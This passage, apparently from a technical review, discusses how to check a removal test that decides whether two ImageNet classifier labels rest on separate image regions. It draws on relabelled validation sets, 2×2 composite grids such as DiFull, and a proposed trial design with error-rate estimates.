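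| Inpainted background | 0.34, 0.62 | 0.51, 0.47 | no |

"Baseball" must fall to 0.1026 or less, and "ballplayer" must keep at least 0.3872. Both labels keep at least 80% of their original scores in the controls, as required. But "baseball" falls only to 0.34 in the inpainted version, so the certificate fails the check. The next step is to look at the inpainted picture. If it contains a new ball, the fill caused the failure and another generator is worth trying. If the ball is gone and the background looks natural, the patch probably caused the further drop from 0.34 to 0.098. A failure with a blurred version is harder to interpret, because the blur may have left enough of the ball to recognise.

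The region for "ballplayer" needs the same check, and the two labels should be judged to rest on separate regions only if both regions pass. If either fails, the pair is undecided, because a failed check doesn't show that the labels share a region.

A δ-overlapping verdict requires that masking the shared region suppress both labels with every fill, and that masking the controls suppress neither. It also requires repeating the search for separate regions with at least one other fill, preferably inpainting. The verdict depends on that search failing, and patches that lower every high score can make it fail.

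Masking two regions and four control positions for each, with four fills, takes 40 runs of the classifier, plus one on the original image. ResNet-50 processed a batch of 128 images in about 0.04 seconds on the graphics card that Jain and colleagues used, so inpainting would take most of the time. No one appears to have published a certificate for a pair of labels that has been checked this way.

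## Relabelled and composite images: checking the verdicts against known objects

To measure how often a "same" or "different" verdict is right, we need images for which we already know the answer. ImageNet's original labels don't provide it because they name only one thing per photograph, which helps explain why the removal test still has no published success rate. Researchers have since relabelled many of the photographs more fully, and others have built composite images from photographs of known classes.

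### How many photographs need several labels

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Six classifiers proposed labels, and five people judged each proposal. The resulting 57,553 labels, called ReaL, cover 46,837 photographs, and the other 3,163 have no label. About 29% of the photographs that people re-examined contain either several objects or one object with several synonymous labels, and this figure doesn't separate the two. For about half of the photographs, all the classifiers agreed with the original label, and Beyer and colleagues kept it without asking anyone. ReaL can therefore miss a second object in these photographs.

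Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, labelled the same photographs from scratch. Seven trained annotators boxed every object that stood out on first viewing and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. They found several labels in 33.3% of the photographs, no ImageNet object in 3.8%, and a wrong original label in about 12%. The share with several labels depends partly on how hard people look. The annotators first tried to label everything they could find, including objects a few dozen pixels across, but changed the rule when this proved too subjective. The team is still checking the annotations but expects only minor changes.

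Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet’s Multi-Object Nature*, relabelled the 1.28 million training photographs automatically. A program called MaskCut outlines likely objects by grouping patches that a neural network represents in similar ways. A small classifier then names each outlined region. To check the method, a doctoral student reviewed its results on 250 validation photographs. Fifty of these came from photographs where the automatic labels matched ReaL exactly, and the outlines fitted the named objects well in 94% of those fifty.

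| Project | Photographs | Share with several labels | Location of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 validation | 14.9% | none |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.28 million training | 20.5% | automatic outline |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 validation | 33.3% | box checked by a person |

These are percentages of photographs, not of pairs of high-scoring labels. A photograph of a keyboard and a mouse matters here only if the classifier gives both labels a high score. Someone could measure how common each case is, without new annotation, by running a classifier on the validation photographs, keeping pairs where both labels score above 0.1, and checking them against the boxes Volkov and colleagues published. Beyer and colleagues found that classifiers' second and third labels are correct much less often than their first, so many second labels are probably wrong, like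 "Labrador retriever" for the ridgeback.

### Two correct names for one object

Two labels that rest on the same region can both be right, as several photographs in Volkov and colleagues show. One is of a cardigan made of wool, and both "cardigan" and "wool" are ImageNet labels. Another is of a wall clock that is also an analog clock. A removal test that found one shared region for "wall clock" and "analog clock" would be correct, but dropping either label because of that result would discard a correct answer.

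Volkov and colleagues don't give a total for objects with more than one label, but their figures imply a minimum. Of the 16,666 photographs with several labels, 15,754 have a second box with its own label. The remaining 912, or 1.8% of all validation photographs, have a single box with several labels. The true number is higher, because a photograph with several boxes can also contain an object with two names. The annotators also chose only one label from near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook".

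The 15,754 photographs with at least two differently labelled boxes make up 31.5% of the validation set. That share overstates how many contain separate objects, because the annotators also labelled parts, such as the space bar on a keyboard.

Near-synonyms appear together very often in ReaL. The supplement to *Unlocking ImageNet’s Multi-Object Nature* reports that 91% of the 168 photographs labelled "sunglasses" are also labelled "sunglass". The main paper counts 26 ambiguous pairs of this and similar kinds, while the supplement counts 34. The automatic method usually misses the second name because it gives each region only one label.

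Two ReaL labels for one object aren't always both correct, though. According to the supplement, some dogs have two breed labels because the breeds were hard to tell apart. The photographs where annotators deliberately gave one box several labels are therefore a better source of objects with two correct names.

### What the annotations leave open

Even perfect annotations would record only what is in the picture, not which pixels the classifier used. Karjauv makes this objection to relabelling in general, arguing that it can show which categories a model recognises but not whether the object or its surroundings led to the answer.

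In ReaL, 87% of photographs of desktop computers also have the label "monitor". A network trained on such photographs could learn to use the monitor as its evidence for "desktop computer". If a photograph showed both objects, the network might then base both scores on the monitor. The removal test would correctly report one shared region, but anyone who graded it by the annotations, which list two objects, would count this as an error.

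Classifiers seem to learn more than which objects are present. Choosing at random among the correct ReaL labels for photographs in the "desktop computer" class would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but two strong classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that such classifiers have learned biases in how ImageNet's labels were chosen.

Cropping gives more direct evidence that surroundings matter. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, on complete photographs and then on only the largest labelled object in each. Its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. Some of this drop may come from the unfamiliar framing, and the largest object is not always the easiest to recognise.

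### Photographs in a grid

In a composite image, the experimenter decides where each object goes. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, placed four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. They used only photographs that the classifier had labelled with a score of at least 0.99 on their own. For the label of cell $i$, they measured the share of positive attribution inside that cell:

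$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)},$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A map confined to the correct cell gets 1, and a map spread evenly over the grid gets 0.25.

But we can know where the object is without knowing which cells affected the score. In one grid, two opposite corners contained different kinds of dog. The classifier had recognised each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog also affected the logit for the first dog's label. A map that marks both dogs would get a low $L_i$, even though it may describe the classifier correctly.

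Rao and colleagues solved this with a design called DiFull. It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own copy of the final classification layers. The logit for the top-left label then depends only on the top-left photograph, because no other pixels are connected to it. They also put another photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class.

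The tests used VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method for each type of grid. Grad-CAM, which gives each feature a single weight for the whole grid, marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one was connected to the logit. RISE also performed poorly because pixels outside the correct cell get credit when the same random mask covers them and the object.

Integrated gradients scored almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection. On the ordinary grid, its positive pixels were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Smoothing the map helped a great deal. On VGG-11, smoothing with a filter 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel grid gave better results than Grad-CAM. This somewhat supports averaging integrated gradients within segments, as the removal test does, though many segments are much smaller than that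 filter.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trends in deeper networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They also note that a blank cell can still affect the logit, so only cutting the cell's connections guarantees that it has no effect. DiFull therefore separates the cell that can affect a logit from those that can't, but it can't show which pixels inside the connected cell the classifier used.

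### A study that would give a success rate

These materials would be enough for a proper trial of the removal test. The "different" cases could be composites of two photographs with unrelated labels, placed side by side. Volkov and colleagues found 31,448 validation photographs with exactly one label, which is plenty for making these composites. The trial would keep only composites in which the classifier scores both labels at 0.2 or higher.

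The experimenter would then redact the whole left half, restore it, and redact the whole right half. If each redaction removes one label and leaves the other, the two halves certify that the labels rest on different parts of the image, and a search that fails to find separate regions has made a mistake. Otherwise, the right answer remains unknown, and the experimenter should exclude that composite and report how many were excluded.

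The blank half might still have caused the change in scores. To rule this out for some of the composites, the experimenter could disconnect the halves as in DiFull, take each label's logit from its own half, and average the two halves' logits for all other labels. Redacting the left half would then leave the right-hand label's logit unchanged. But the disconnected network is a different classifier, so the experimenter should report its error rate separately.

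The "same" cases are harder to construct. Volkov and colleagues produced 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one annotated object, and the trial could use those where two rival labels both score at least 0.2. We still wouldn't know whether the two labels rest on the same pixels. If two breed labels for one dog pass as δ-disjoint, the verdict may be correct about the pixels, even though it would be wrong to conclude that there are two dogs.

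As a control, a tester could copy one label's weights and constant in the classifier's last layer and add them as label 1,001, which creates two labels certain to rest on the same pixels. The two labels would have equal logits on every image, so no redaction could silence one without silencing the other at any δ below 0.5. If the original label used to score 0.9 on an image, both would now score about 0.47. If redacting the whole image silences both, the correct verdict is δ-overlapping.

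| Images | What we know | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Composite whose halves both pass | The labels are δ-disjoint | Any other verdict |
| One photograph with a copied label | The labels are δ-overlapping | Any other verdict |
| One object with two rival labels | Only one object is present | Concluding from δ-disjoint that there are two |

The trial should report each error rate separately for every tolerance, classifier and fill, because a combined rate could hide large differences. Reasonable choices would be VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, with four fills: average colour, black, random image colours and blur. One search could cover several tolerances if the program recorded both scores after every redaction.

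With 500 composites and 500 single-object photographs, a 10% error rate in either group would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If the same images suited all three classifiers, the trial would take about eight days at the speeds Mummani and colleagues reported for their laptop. Inpainting is probably too slow for every step of a search, but it could check the final certificates.

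Composites of whole photographs are easier than most real scenes, because the objects don't touch or share a background. According to Gevaert and colleagues, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from COCO into photographs of scenes, so the objects' locations are known and the setting is less artificial. A harder trial could paste in two objects and move them closer together until the test no longer separates them. The trial should also record whether the segments fit the objects, because when Chen and colleagues tried SAM 2, the same settings worked well on some photographs but divided objects too finely or missed them in others.

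How far to trust a verdict depends on both the test's error rates and how often high-scoring pairs name two objects rather than one. Suppose the test returned "different" for 80% of pairs that name two objects and for 10% of pairs that name one. If 30% of all high-scoring pairs named two objects, 77% of the "different" verdicts would be right about the objects. If only 10% did, 47% would be.
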